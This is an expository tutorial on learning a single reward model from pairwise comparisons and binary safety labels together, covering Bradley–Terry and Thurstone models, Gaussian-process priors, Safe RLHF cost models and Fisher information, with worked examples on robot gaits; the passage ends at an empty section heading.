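# Learning a reward model from pairwise comparisons and binary safety labels together

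## What are the two kinds of feedback, and what is learned from them?

Reward modelling is a machine learning technique for learning what a person wants from their judgments when nobody can write the goal as a formula. The person judges examples of behaviour, such as a robot's walk or a chatbot's answer. A program then fits a function to the judgments, and engineers use the function to select or train better behaviour. The person can judge which of two behaviours is better, or whether a single behaviour is safe. Since 2020, robotics researchers have fitted one function to both kinds of judgment at once, so that its scores rank the behaviours and those below a certain score count as unsafe.

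For example, a user might watch a legged robot walk with three different gaits, or ways of walking. Engineers set each gait with a few numbers, such as step length and step duration. Gait A is smooth, gait B is stiff but steady, and gait C pitches the robot so far forward that it nearly falls.

The theory assumes that each gait has a utility $r$, an unknown number that measures how good the gait is to the user. For example, three gaits might have utilities $r(A)=2$, $r(B)=1$ and $r(C)=-1$. The user never states these numbers, and probably could not, but gives two kinds of feedback about the gaits. A comparison is a judgment that one of two items is better than the other, such as "A is better than B". A safety label is a judgment that a single item is safe or unsafe, such as "C is unsafe". Statisticians call this an ordinal label because its categories, here only two, are ordered. A reward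 model is the function that a program fits to this feedback to estimate the utility of gaits the user has judged and of gaits nobody has tried.

Each person has their own utilities, and pooling comparisons from several people can hide them. In *Paired Comparisons*, Bradley (1982) recounts a small experiment in which two tasters compared roast pork from hogs on three diets. Each diet appeared in ten of each taster's comparisons. One taster chose the first diet once, and the other chose it seven times. Across both tasters, the three diets were chosen 8, 12 and 10 times, close to what we would expect if diet made no difference.

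A utility function, which gives each item a number of this kind, exists if the user's preferences are consistent. *A tutorial on learning from preferences and choices with Gaussian Processes* (Benavoli and Azzimonti, 2026) traces this result to Debreu in 1954. Consistency means that the user never prefers both A to B and B to A, and that if A is no better than B, and B is no better than C, then A is no better than C. Real people break these rules, so models usually keep the utility and add random noise to it. Another approach drops utility and learns a function that takes two items and predicts which one the user will prefer. This function can represent circular preferences, such as A over B, B over C and C over A, but it doesn't give each gait its own number to compare with a safety threshold.

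### Why researchers ask for comparisons

People's scores are not dependable enough to settle both how the gaits rank and which are acceptable, though asking the user to score each gait out of ten looks simpler. Simpson and Gurevych (2019), in *Scalable Bayesian Preference Learning for Crowds*, point out that one person's 4 out of 5 may be another's 3 out of 5, and that the same person may score inconsistently over time. They cite earlier studies in which choosing from a pair was quicker or more accurate than giving a rating. Bradley came to comparisons from testing tastes and smells, where there is no natural measuring scale and a taster's senses tire when judging many samples at once.

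Work on exoskeletons, which are powered frames that move the wearer's legs, gives a similar reason. Walking in one is unfamiliar, and *Preference-Based Learning for Exoskeleton Gait Optimization* (Tucker, Novoseller and colleagues, 2019) says that users can compare two walks more easily and reliably than they can score either one. A follow-up, *Human Preference-Based Learning for High-dimensional Optimization of Exoskeleton Walking Gaits* (2020), cites several studies to support the claim that comparisons are more reliable.

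The claim is plausible, but some of the evidence for it comes from a different setting. *ROIAL* (Li, Tucker and colleagues, 2020) repeats it for exoskeleton users and cites a 2005 study of clicks on search results. The claim also raises a concern about safety labels, the method's other kind of feedback. A safety label is a very coarse score, so whatever makes a user's "7 out of 10" drift during a long session could also change what the user considers safe.

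### From utilities to probabilities

A user who likes A better than B will not say so every time. The model therefore needs a rule that turns a gap in utility into a probability, and the common choice is the logistic function,

$$\sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}},$$

which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. It gives 0.5 at zero, 0.73 at 1 and 0.95 at 3. The Bradley–Terry model applies it to the difference in utility:

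$$P(A \succ B) = \sigma\big(r(A) - r(B)\big),$$

where $A \succ B$ means that the user prefers A to B. With the utilities above, the user picks A over B 73 per cent of the time, B over C 88 per cent, and A over C 95 per cent. Close pairs produce wavering answers and distant pairs produce steady ones. An older way of writing the same model gives each item a positive strength $p = e^{r}$ and sets the probability that A wins at $p_A/(p_A+p_B)$. For the example that is 7.39 divided by 10.11, again 0.73.

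In practice we observe the user's answers but not the utilities, so we have to estimate the utilities from the answers. The likelihood is the probability that the model assigns to the observed answers, taken as a function of the unknown utilities. Suppose the user compares gaits A and B four times and chooses A the first three times and B the last. If the two gaits had equal utility, the probability of those answers would be $0.5^4$, or about 0.063. If A's utility were higher by 1, the probability would be 0.105. If it were higher by 3, the probability would fall to 0.041, because a user with such a strong preference would rarely choose B even once in four comparisons. A maximum-likelihood fit chooses the utilities that maximize the likelihood. In this example the best-fitting gap is about 1.10, which gives A a probability of 3/4 in each comparison, equal to the observed fraction.

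If the user chooses A all four times, the likelihood keeps rising as the gap widens, so no finite gap is best. A prior solves this problem. It is a probability distribution over the utilities that the analyst fixes before seeing any answers, and the fit weighs it against the likelihood. If the prior treats the gap as normally distributed around zero with a standard deviation of 1, the most probable gap after four wins out of four is about 1.04. Bradley regarded unbeaten items as a rare problem in applications, but one of his worked examples has 372 judgments of only four products. Li and colleagues had 40 trials per user and 1,750 possible gaits. With data that sparse, the estimates depend heavily on the prior.

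Language-model developers fit the same equation at a larger scale. As Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes it, they take a language model, add a small layer that outputs a single number for a prompt and its response, and train it to minimise

$$-\log \sigma\big(r_{\text{chosen}} - r_{\text{rejected}}\big),$$

averaged over all the comparisons. Minimising this loss is the same thing as maximising the likelihood. The logarithm turns a long product of probabilities into a sum. In the gait example, with the utilities as given, the loss is 0.31 when the user picks A over B and 1.31 when the user picks B.

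### What a comparison leaves open

Comparisons can rank two items that were never compared directly. One of Bradley's examples is a taste test of four versions of a product, with 372 judgments. No taster compared version 3 with version 4, but the fitted model still ranks them because tasters compared each with versions 1 and 2. The estimated strengths, 0.23 for version 3 and 0.14 for version 4, imply that version 3 would beat version 4 about 62 per cent of the time. The model also agreed well with the results for pairs that tasters did compare. For example, it predicted that version 2 would beat version 1 in about 116 of 140 tastings, and the actual count was 112.

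But those 372 judgments don't show whether any of the four was fit to eat. More comparisons would not help, because the probability of each choice depends only on differences in utility. If we subtract 10 from every utility in the gait example, A, B and C move to −8, −9 and −11, but the differences between them stay the same. The likelihood of any set of comparisons, however large, therefore stays the same too. Lambert states the general rule that adding the same constant to every score changes nothing. A user who would happily walk beside the robot in all three gaits can therefore give the same comparisons as a user who thinks all three will end in a fall. A prior centred on zero does fix the utilities, but the analyst chose that zero, and it is unrelated to what the user would tolerate.

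A program needs only the order of the gaits to find the user's favourite. But the order isn't enough to decide whether to run an untried gait at all, because a gait that is "worse than A" could be anything from slightly stiff to dangerous. Safety labels help locate the safety threshold $\beta$, the utility at which the user is equally likely to call an item safe or unsafe. If the user calls A and B safe and C unsafe, the threshold probably falls between the utilities of B and C.

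The meaning of the label depends on what users are asked. Li and colleagues used four categories and told users that the lowest was for a gait so unsafe or uncomfortable that they would never want to repeat it. That wording puts discomfort and danger in the same category, which may suit an exoskeleton better than a robot walking past other people.

### Where the pieces came from

The psychologist Louis Thurstone supplied the basic idea in 1927, in *A Law of Comparative Judgment*. He was interested in qualities that people can judge but no instrument measures, such as the excellence of handwriting. He proposed that a specimen makes a slightly different impression each time someone looks at it, that these impressions are normally distributed along a mental scale, and that the judge picks whichever specimen makes the higher impression at that moment. The proportion of judgments in favour of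 one specimen then gives the distance between the two on the scale. In his simplest case, a specimen that wins 75 per cent of the time lies about 0.95 standard deviations above the other. He wrote that the origin of the scale "is arbitrary" and suggested setting one specimen at zero for convenience.

Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published their model in 1952. Bradley later called it a heuristic extension of the ordinary two-outcome experiment and acknowledged that Zermelo seems to have proposed it first, in 1929, to rank chess players. He found that it gives very similar results to Thurstone's version in applications.

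Both models estimate a separate number for each item, which is of little use when there are thousands of possible gaits and only time to try forty. In *Preference Learning with Gaussian Processes*, Chu and Ghahramani (2005) replaced these numbers with a function of the item's features. Their prior, a Gaussian process, is a distribution over functions under which items with similar features tend to have similar utilities. One comparison between two gaits therefore also shifts the estimates for similar gaits that haven't been tried. Their *Gaussian Processes for Ordinal Regression* (2005) treats ordered labels in a similar way, with thresholds that divide a hidden function's values into categories.

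Both halves of the method thus existed by 2005, and both assumed the same kind of hidden function. The robotics groups that combined them started with comparisons. Tucker and colleagues had asked exoskeleton users for comparisons and suggested improvements. Li and colleagues added ordinal labels and multiplied the two likelihoods. Cosner, Tucker and colleagues (2021), in *Safety-Aware Preference-Based Learning for Safety-Critical Control*, reduced the labels to "safe" and "unsafe" for a four-legged robot. Language-model researchers took up a related loss in 2023 with Safe RLHF, which learns costs with a Bradley–Terry model, according to *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Preference-based Constraint Inference* (2026). A cost model scores harmfulness, with higher scores being worse and zero separating safe from unsafe.

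### What the joint fit assumes

Fitting one function to both kinds of answer takes three assumptions, which Cosner and colleagues state explicitly: there is a single scale, both kinds of answer share it, and every unsafe behaviour ranks below every safe one. A user who picks gait C over the safe gait B because they enjoy watching it, but still calls C unsafe, does not fit these assumptions. Bradley found a similar problem in food testing. When his model failed, often one product had a characteristic that the others lacked, which may have swayed judgments whenever that product was compared.

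Learning from comparisons and labels also requires a noise model. The logistic curve is a separate assumption for each kind of feedback, and the fitted utilities are accurate only to the extent that the curve matches how people make mistakes.

The combined likelihood also assumes that answers are independent given the utilities, so once the utilities are known, one answer gives no further information about another. Cosner and colleagues assume independence among the comparisons, among the labels, and between the two sets. Thurstone doubted that the two judgments within a single comparison are independent, since a judge in a generous mood may see both specimens as better than usual. His full equation has a correlation term to allow for this, but the combined likelihood does not.

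## How do comparisons and safety labels enter one likelihood?

Because the answers are independent given the utilities, the combined likelihood is the product of the probabilities of the individual answers. It therefore needs only two formulas, one for a comparison and one for a safety label, and both must use the same utility. Cosner and colleagues wrote their formulas for the settings of a robot's controller, but the algebra doesn't depend on robots.

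### One factor for each answer

For comparisons they use the Bradley–Terry model with a noise scale $c_p$. The probability that the user prefers gait $a_1$ to gait $a_2$ is

$$P(a_1 \succ a_2 \mid r) = \sigma\!\left(\frac{r(a_1)-r(a_2)}{c_p}\right).$$

The noise scale $c_p$ sets how large a gap in utility must be before the answers become reliable. With a gap of 1, the better gait has an 88 per cent chance of being preferred if $c_p = 0.5$, 73 per cent if $c_p = 1$, and 62 per cent if $c_p = 2$.

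A safety label concerns one gait, so its formula measures that gait's utility against the safety threshold $\beta$:

$$P(a \text{ unsafe} \mid r) = \sigma\!\left(\frac{\beta-r(a)}{c_o}\right), \qquad P(a \text{ safe} \mid r) = 1-\sigma\!\left(\frac{\beta-r(a)}{c_o}\right).$$

Safety labels have their own noise scale $c_o$, since a person may be more or less consistent when labeling safety than when making comparisons. Cosner and colleagues chose $\beta$ and both noise scales before their experiments.

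Suppose the user gives $K$ comparisons, with $a_{k1}$ the preferred gait in the $k$th, and $M$ labels, with $y_k$ the label of gait $a_k$. Multiplying within each type gives

$$P(D_p \mid r) = \prod_{k=1}^{K} \sigma\!\left(\frac{r(a_{k1})-r(a_{k2})}{c_p}\right), \qquad P(D_o \mid r) = \prod_{k=1}^{M} P(y_k \mid r(a_k)),$$

and multiplying the two types gives the combined likelihood:

$$P(D \mid r) = P(D_p \mid r)\,P(D_o \mid r).$$

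The fit is joint because the same $r$ appears in both products. If the program raises B's utility to fit B's win over C, it also raises the probability that the user calls B safe. Separate fits would produce one function for ranking and another for classifying, and the two could contradict each other.

### The three gaits again

Take utilities of 1.5 for gait A, 0.5 for B and −1.0 for C, a threshold of 0, and both noise scales equal to 1. The user prefers A to B and B to C, and labels A and B safe and C unsafe. Each answer contributes one factor:

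| Answer | Gap in utility | Probability | Negative logarithm |
|---|---|---|---|
| A over B | 1.0 | 0.731 | 0.313 |
| B over C | 1.5 | 0.818 | 0.201 |
| A safe | 1.5 | 0.818 | 0.201 |
| B safe | 0.5 | 0.622 | 0.474 |
| C unsafe | 1.0 | 0.731 | 0.313 |

The comparison probabilities multiply to about 0.598 and the label probabilities to about 0.372, so the combined likelihood is about 0.222. These utilities agree with every answer, and their likelihood is well above the 0.031 that any set of answers would have if all three gaits sat on the threshold, since five two-way questions have 32 possible sets of answers.

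This likelihood is useful when we compare it with the likelihood of other utilities. If we lower B to −0.5, just below the threshold, and leave A and C unchanged, the order of the gaits stays the same and the comparison product falls only slightly, to 0.548. The label product falls to 0.226 because the user called B safe. The combined likelihood is then 0.124, so the user's answers are almost twice as likely under the original utilities.

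### More than two categories

Li and colleagues had already written the label term for any number of ordered categories, such as "bad", "neutral" and "good". With $m$ categories there are thresholds $-\infty = b_0 < b_1 < \dots < b_m = \infty$, and the probability of label $y$ is

$$P(y \mid r, a) = \sigma\!\left(\frac{b_y-r(a)}{c_o}\right)-\sigma\!\left(\frac{b_{y-1}-r(a)}{c_o}\right).$$

With two categories, the outer thresholds contribute 1 and 0, and the formula reduces to the safe/unsafe version with $b_1 = \beta$. With three, the middle label can be the least likely even for a gait at the center of its range, if that range is narrow relative to the noise. For example, with thresholds at 0 and 1 and a noise scale of 1, gait B, at 0.5, is in the middle of "neutral", but the formula gives "neutral" a probability of only 0.24 and each of the other labels 0.38.

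A little algebra shows what a middle label contributes. If $u$ and $l$ stand for the two arguments in the formula, upper and lower, then

$$\sigma(u)-\sigma(l) = \sigma(u)\,\sigma(-l)\,\big(1-e^{-(u-l)}\big).$$

The last factor depends only on the width of the category and the noise scale. A "neutral" label therefore affects the estimated utilities in the same way as two yes-or-no labels, one placing the gait below the upper threshold and one placing it above the lower.

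### A label as a comparison with a threshold item

Because $1-\sigma(z) = \sigma(-z)$, we can rewrite the probability of a "safe" label as

$$P(a \text{ safe} \mid r) = \sigma\!\left(\frac{r(a)-\beta}{c_o}\right).$$

Now imagine a gait $t$, the threshold item, whose utility is exactly $\beta$. The comparison formula gives

$$P(a \succ t \mid r) = \sigma\!\left(\frac{r(a)-\beta}{c_p}\right).$$

If $c_o = c_p$, these expressions are identical. Calling B safe then counts the same as preferring B to $t$, and calling C unsafe counts the same as preferring $t$ to C. The five answers in the example become five comparisons among four items, one of which has its utility fixed at 0.

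Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023) make this argument for a language model's responses in *Safe RLHF*. Their cost model scores harm, so the direction is reversed and an unsafe response "beats" the threshold item, which they call a virtual response. Nobody has to write the virtual response, because only its score of zero enters the formula. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Preference-based Constraint Inference* applies the idea to trajectories, which are an agent's sequences of states and actions. Its threshold item is a hypothetical trajectory with a true total cost equal to the permitted limit and an estimated cost of zero. Neither paper uses separate noise scales, which amounts to setting both to 1, so the equivalence is exact in their formulas.

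A safety label can be treated as a comparison with a threshold item only if both kinds of answer follow the same curve at the same scale. If $c_p = 0.5$ and $c_o = 1$, for example, gait B beats the threshold item 73 per cent of the time, but the user calls B safe only 62 per cent of the time. The logistic function works, and so does any other symmetric curve.

One standard account of noise implies that people's judgments don't meet that condition. *A unified framework for closed-form nonparametric regression, classification, preference and mixed problems* (Benavoli, Azzimonti and Piga, 2020) gives a version in which each look at an item adds normally distributed noise with standard deviation $\sigma_v$. A label involves one noisy impression, but a comparison involves two, so the noise in their difference has standard deviation $\sqrt{2}\,\sigma_v$. If $\sigma_v = 1$ and a gait lies one unit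 above the threshold, the user calls it safe 84 per cent of the time but would prefer it to an item at the threshold only 76 per cent of the time. The two figures agree only if the user's idea of "safe enough" varies from one judgment to the next as much as their impression of a gait does.

The threshold item can also appear in the question itself. Rho and Lee (2025), in *Best of mini-N in-loop Sampling*, let people who judge a language model's responses reject all of them. They fix the score of this "outside option" at zero and set the probability of choosing response $i$ to

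$$\frac{e^{R_i}}{1+\sum_j e^{R_j}},$$

where the 1 is $e^0$, the term for rejecting everything. For gaits A and B the formula gives 63 per cent for A, 23 per cent for B and 14 per cent for neither. When the user does pick a gait, it is A 73 per cent of the time, as in an ordinary comparison. One question thus yields both a ranking and a threshold, though a user who picks A hasn't told us whether B was acceptable. Rho and Lee note that an earlier dataset, HelpSteer2-Preference, already offered a "neither response is valid" option, but its makers removed those cases before training.

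### Finding the utilities

As with comparisons alone, a fitting program minimises the negative logarithm of the likelihood:

$$L(r) = \sum_{k=1}^{K}\log\!\Big(1+e^{-(r(a_{k1})-r(a_{k2}))/c_p}\Big)+\sum_{k=1}^{M}\log\!\Big(1+e^{-\ell_k(r(a_k)-\beta)/c_o}\Big).$$

Here $\ell_k$ is +1 for a "safe" label and −1 for an "unsafe" one. In the example the comparisons contribute 0.515 and the labels 0.989, for a total of 1.503.

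This function is convex in the utilities, so any local minimum is also a global minimum. Each term has the form $\log(1+e^{-z})$, whose second derivative, $\sigma(z)\sigma(-z)$, is always positive, so each term is convex in $z$. Since $z$ is a linear function of the utilities, each term is also convex in the utilities, and a sum of convex functions is convex. The argument also covers middle categories, since each splits into two terms of this form and a constant. It requires fixed noise scales, however, and convexity is not guaranteed if a program estimates the scales along with the utilities.

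The slope of each term shows how one answer moves the estimates. With noise scales of 1, an answer pushes the utilities by one minus the probability the model gave it, so less probable answers push harder. In the example, B is pushed down by 0.27 for losing to A, up by 0.18 for beating C, and up by 0.38 for the "safe" label, a net push of 0.29 upwards. Each comparison pushes its winner up and its loser down by equal amounts, so only labels can raise or lower the gaits as a group.

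Like four wins out of four, these five consistent answers have no finite best fit. Doubling every utility, for example, raises the likelihood from 0.222 to 0.515. Cosner and colleagues therefore add a Gaussian-process prior. Before any feedback, the utilities of all the gaits follow a joint normal distribution with mean zero and a covariance matrix $\Sigma$. Each entry of $\Sigma$ comes from a kernel, a function of how far apart two gaits are. Theirs is the squared exponential, which in its simplest form is

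$$k(a_i,a_j) = s^2\exp\!\left(-\frac{\lVert a_i-a_j\rVert^2}{2\lambda^2}\right),$$

where $s^2$ is the prior variance and the length scale $\lambda$ sets how quickly the link between two gaits fades with distance. Adding the negative logarithm of this prior, and dropping constants, gives the quantity to minimise:

$$S(r) = L(r)+\tfrac{1}{2}\,r^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}r.$$

The added term curves upwards in every direction, so $S$ has exactly one minimum. The utilities at that minimum are the maximum a posteriori estimate, the most probable utilities given the prior and the answers.

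Suppose the prior treats the three gaits as unrelated and gives each utility a variance of 1. The estimates are then 0.72 for A, 0.31 for B and −0.63 for C. They put the gaits in the right order and on the right sides of the threshold, but all three are closer to zero than the utilities in the table, because the prior is centred at zero and five answers are only weak evidence against it.

Both robotics groups use the Laplace approximation to quantify the uncertainty in their estimates. It replaces the true posterior, the distribution of the utilities given the answers, with a normal distribution centred on the estimate. The covariance is the inverse of the matrix of second derivatives of $S$ at the minimum, so sharper curvature means less uncertainty. In the example the standard deviations are 0.84, 0.79 and 0.84, not much below the prior's 1. The approximation still gives a 23 per cent chance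 that C lies above the threshold.

The kernel extends these results to untried gaits. If a fourth gait has a prior correlation of 0.8 with A and none with B or C, its estimated utility is 0.8 times A's, or 0.58, with a standard deviation of 0.90. A robot can use such estimates to decide which gait to try next.

### When a normal distribution fits badly

The Laplace approximation is symmetric, but the true posterior usually isn't. A "safe" label makes low utilities improbable and leaves high ones almost unchanged, so the posterior is lopsided. How much this matters depends on the width of the prior. With a prior variance of 1, a gait with one "safe" label has a 25 per cent chance of really being below the threshold, and the Laplace approximation gives 27 per cent. With a prior variance of 50, the exact figure is 4.5 per cent and the approximation gives 24. Both examples use the normal-noise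 version of the label formula with a noise scale of 1. By symmetry, with the wider prior, the approximation would give a gait with one "unsafe" label a 24 per cent chance of being safe, when the exact figure is 4.5. Overestimating safety in this way is the more troubling error if a program uses these probabilities to choose which gaits to run.

Benavoli, Azzimonti and Piga (2020) avoid the approximation in *Preferential Bayesian optimisation with Skew Gaussian Processes*. They prove that with normal noise the exact posterior is a skew Gaussian process, which generalises the Gaussian process to allow asymmetry, and they give an efficient way to sample from it. Their method handles comparisons and valid/non-valid labels together. Their motivating example is a machine that produces nothing at some settings. Those settings get a non-valid label but never enter a comparison.

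They conclude that the Laplace approximation is usually very poor, and in their optimisation tests the exact method found good settings in fewer steps and less computing time. Their illustration in the companion paper, with 45 comparisons among 25 points, uses a prior variance of 50, where we would expect the approximation to be inaccurate. Their proof covers normal noise, not the logistic curve that the robotics groups use. Their conclusion is a good reason to check the approximation in a robotics experiment, but it doesn't show how large the error was in past experiments.

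Variational inference is more flexible about the form of the likelihood. It still uses a normal distribution, but adjusts the centre and spread to bring it as close as possible to the true posterior, where Laplace looks only at the curvature around the peak. Wu, Sanders and colleagues (2025), in *Mixed Likelihood Variational Gaussian Processes*, extend it to several types of answer about one hidden function $f$. Their program maximises

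$$\sum_{t=1}^{T}\mathbb{E}_{q}\big[\log p_t(y^{(t)} \mid f)\big]-\mathrm{KL}(q,p),$$

where $q$ is the fitted distribution, $p$ is the prior, $p_t$ is the likelihood for answers of type $t$, and KL measures how far $q$ has moved from the prior. Adding another kind of feedback means adding another term to the sum.

In the robot test, one author watched pairs of videos of four-legged robots, chose the more natural walk 472 times, and rated each choice for confidence from 1 to 3. Over 100 random splits of the data, models that used the ratings predicted held-out choices better than models that used the choices alone. A second test used existing data from five people who had each felt 50 pairs of printed surfaces and said which was rougher. Confidence ratings helped for four of them. The fifth had given the top rating of 9 almost half the time, so that person's ratings carried little information.

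These results support mixing feedback types, but they are weak evidence for safety labels in particular. The only person who judged the robots was an author. More importantly, Wu and colleagues model confidence as depending on the size of the gap between two utilities, so confidence ratings, like comparisons, can refine a ranking but cannot determine a safety threshold.

### The same terms as a training loss

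In Safe RLHF the fitted function is a neural network, a cost model $C_\psi(y,x)$, which scores response $y$ to prompt $x$ and has adjustable weights $\psi$. Dai and colleagues train it to minimise

$$-\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log\sigma(C_\psi(y_w,x)-C_\psi(y_l,x))\big]-\mathbb{E}\big[\log\sigma(s_w C_\psi(y_w,x))+\log\sigma(s_l C_\psi(y_l,x))\big].$$

Here $y_w$ is the more harmful response of a pair and $y_l$ the less harmful one, $s$ is +1 for a harmful response and −1 for a harmless one, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over the data. If we define cost as $\beta - r$, the three gaits have costs of −1.5, −0.5 and 1.0, and the loss uses exactly the probabilities in the table. Every pair comes with one comparison and two labels, so a response that appears in several pairs has its label counted each time. Unlike the robot user's comparisons, these record which response is more harmful. A separate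 reward model learns helpfulness from its own comparisons.

With a network instead of a Gaussian process, gradient descent is no longer guaranteed to reach the best fit, because the loss is still convex in the scores but the scores are a complicated function of the weights. Minimising this loss also loses the standard deviation that the Gaussian process gave, leaving only a single score for each response.

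*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes reward-model training as logistic regression on differences in reward, and points out that the zero is arbitrary for each prompt separately. The two responses in a comparison answer the same prompt, so adding 5 to every score for one prompt and subtracting 3 from every score for another doesn't change the likelihood of the comparisons. If we train only on comparisons, we therefore can't know whether a score of 1 means the same thing for a medical question as for a joke. Safety labels add terms that apply logistic regression to the scores themselves, which ties every prompt to the same zero.

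That zero depends on how developers sample the data. Rho and Lee warn against balancing accepted and rejected cases before training their outside-option model, a common practice when one category is rare. If developers double the share of rejections relative to the other choices, the fitted scores all fall by $\log 2$, or about 0.69, so a response with a true score of 0.5 falls below zero. More comparisons would not correct this shift, which also occurs in ordinary logistic regression when unsafe labels are oversampled.

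## What does each kind of feedback tell the model that the other cannot?

Comparisons determine the gaps between utilities, and safety labels determine where the utilities lie relative to the threshold. The table shows what each kind of answer misses. It gives the probability of the same five answers under three sets of utilities for the three gaits in the worked example, with the threshold at 0 and both noise scales at 1.

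| Utilities of A, B and C | Two comparisons | Three labels | All five answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5, 0.5, −1.0 | 0.598 | 0.372 | 0.222 |
| 3.5, 2.5, 1.0 | 0.598 | 0.241 | 0.144 |
| 0.5, 1.5, −1.0 | 0.249 | 0.372 | 0.092 |

The second row adds 2 to every utility, which doesn't change the likelihood of the comparisons. But it moves gait C, which the user called unsafe, above the threshold, and the label product falls from 0.372 to 0.241. The third row swaps the original utilities of A and B. Both gaits stay above the threshold, so the likelihood of the labels doesn't change, but the comparison product falls to 0.249 because the user preferred A to B.

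### Where the zero comes from

Comparisons fit equally well after any shift, so the labels and the prior have to determine its size. If we keep the gaps fixed and shift all three gaits' utilities together, the label product peaks at 0.401, after an upward shift of about 0.52. There is a peak only because the user gave both kinds of label. If the user had called A and B safe and never judged C, a larger shift would always make the labels more likely, and only the prior would limit the utilities. An experimenter who runs only gaits that are almost certainly safe collects this kind of data. Those labels suggest that the threshold is below the gaits tried, but not how far below.

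The threshold's numerical value is a convention. Adding 2 to $\beta$ as well as to every utility returns the label product to 0.372, because the label formula depends only on the difference $r(a)-\beta$. Cosner and colleagues could therefore choose $\beta$ in advance without making any set of answers harder to fit. The choice still matters because their prior is centred on zero. With a prior variance of 1, an untried gait has a 50 per cent chance of being above the threshold if $\beta = 0$ and an 84 per cent chance if $\beta = -1$.

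Comparisons reveal the gaps between utilities only because the user sometimes picks the worse gait. If the user always picked the better one, comparisons would reveal only the order, and utilities of 100, 0.5 and −1.0 would fit the answers as well as the original utilities do.

*Learning Linear Utility Functions From Pairwise Comparison Queries* (Ge, Juba and Vorobeychik, 2024) studies what a program can learn when utility is a weighted sum of known features, such as smoothness and speed. If pairs arrive at random and the user makes no errors, the program can efficiently learn to predict further choices. But for many distributions of pairs, it can't recover the weights, because different weights can predict the same choices on almost all the pairs it sees. A program that chooses its own pairs can recover the weights efficiently, whether or not the user makes errors. For example, it could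 adjust a pair until the user's choice flips, which shows how much smoothness the user would give up for speed.

A fitted function can thus rank gaits well and still get the gaps between their scores wrong. If its weights are wrong, it may put a gait unlike any the user has labelled on the wrong side of the safety threshold.

### A separate constant for each prompt

The number of free constants depends on which items people compare. If comparisons link all the items, directly or through other items, there is one free constant. If the items fall into separate groups with no comparisons between them, each group has its own free constant.

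Robot gaits usually form a single group, while a language model's responses form at least one group per prompt. With 1,000 prompts and two responses to each, there are 2,000 scores, but the comparisons constrain only the 1,000 differences between paired scores, leaving 1,000 free constants, one for each prompt.

Suppose the two responses to a medical question have utilities of 2 and 1, so both are safe, and the two responses to a request for a joke have utilities of −1 and −2, so both are unsafe. A model that gives each pair scores of 0.5 and −0.5 fits the comparisons equally well, but a filter that keeps every response above zero would discard a safe medical answer and keep an unsafe joke. Safety labels reveal the error because the four correct labels have a joint probability of 0.415 under the original utilities and 0.055 under the alternative scores.

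A neural network doesn't have an independent constant for each prompt, because all its scores come from the same weights. Training still gives each prompt's scores some overall level, but the comparison data doesn't test whether that level is right. *From Approximation to Emergence* therefore recommends judging a reward model trained on comparisons by its accuracy on held-out pairs, its calibration and its effects in use, not by its raw scores. *Ask a Strong LLM Judge when Your Reward Model is Uncertain* (2025) notes that these models may lack calibration across prompts. Developers who have absolute ratings can instead train a model to predict them.

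The best reward model in *HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2025) gave responses on a standard benchmark scores from −33.5 to 2.7, and a response that scored −15 was equally likely to be the better or the worse of its pair. No fixed cut-off on that scale would separate good responses from bad ones.

Comparing responses across prompts could reduce the free constants to one, but labels would still be needed to fix that one. But each label applies directly to only one response. For a prompt with no labels, or with only "safe" ones, the level of its rewards still depends on what the network has learned from other prompts.

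### How much one answer is worth

Fisher information measures how precisely the answers to a question can pin down an unknown number. For a question with two possible answers, let $d$ be the relevant gap in utility, $c$ the noise scale and $p = \sigma(d/c)$ the probability of the first answer. If $y$ is 1 for the first answer and 0 for the second, the slope of the log-likelihood with respect to $d$ is $(y-p)/c$. Its average is zero, and the Fisher information is the average of its square:

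$$I(d) = p\,\frac{(1-p)^2}{c^2}+(1-p)\,\frac{p^2}{c^2} = \frac{p(1-p)}{c^2}.$$

With many independent answers, the variance of the estimated gap is about 1 divided by the total information. The total information is also the curvature that the Laplace approximation uses.

For a comparison, $d$ is the difference between two utilities. The information about the pair is a matrix,

$$\frac{p(1-p)}{c_p^2}\begin{pmatrix}1&-1\\-1&1\end{pmatrix}.$$

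The vector $(1,1)$ represents an equal shift of both utilities. Multiplying this matrix by that vector gives zero, so comparisons carry no information about such a shift.

For a label, $d = r(a)-\beta$, so the information $p(1-p)/c_o^2$ is about a single utility. In the example, the labels on A, B and C contribute 0.149, 0.235 and 0.197. Their sum, 0.581, is the information about a common shift in all three utilities, which gives a standard error of 1.3. Neighbouring gaits are 1 and 1.5 apart, so three labels locate the threshold only roughly.

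The next table shows how informative a label is at different distances of the gait above the threshold, for a noise scale of 1. The last column gives roughly how many independent labels are needed to estimate that distance with a standard error of 0.5.

| Distance above threshold | Chance of a "safe" label | Information per label | Labels needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0.250 | 16 |
| 1 | 73% | 0.197 | 20 |
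| 2 | 88% | 0.105 | 38 |
| 3 | 95% | 0.045 | 89 |
| 4 | 98% | 0.018 | 226 |

A safety label is most informative at the threshold, where the user could easily give either answer. Four noise units above it, nearly every label is "safe", as the model predicts, so most labels add little information. An "unsafe" label would change the estimate a great deal, but the model predicts that only about 1 in 56 labels there will be "unsafe".

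A smaller noise scale $c_o$ makes labels near the threshold more informative and distant labels less informative. Reducing $c_o$ from 1 to 0.5 raises the Fisher information from a label at the threshold from 0.25 to 1.0, but lowers it from 0.018 to 0.001 for a label four units above the threshold.

Comparisons follow the same formula, so a comparison is most informative about the difference in utility between two gaits when their utilities are equal. A precise estimate of the difference between two poor gaits is of little use for finding the best one, so the designer of a program that chooses questions by information gain has to specify what the information should be about.

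Labels can reveal some of the order within the safe set if the user judges the same gaits repeatedly. Under the model, the user calls A safe 82 per cent of the time and B safe 62 per cent of the time, so A should collect more "safe" labels. Measuring the gap from labels takes about four times as many answers as comparing the gaits directly. For two gaits at 5 and 4, which are equally far apart but much further from the threshold, it takes about 80 times as many. Both figures assume that repeated labels are independent. If the user always gives the same gait the same label, repeating the question adds no information about the order.

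A comparison adds less information when the two safety labels differ. If the user labels one gait safe and another unsafe, the joint model already predicts that the safe one will win the comparison. When the labels match, the comparison provides most of the information about how the two gaits rank. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Preference-based Constraint Inference*, as in Safe RLHF, both items in every compared pair are labeled, so the data contain both cases.

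### Ten labels for a thousand items

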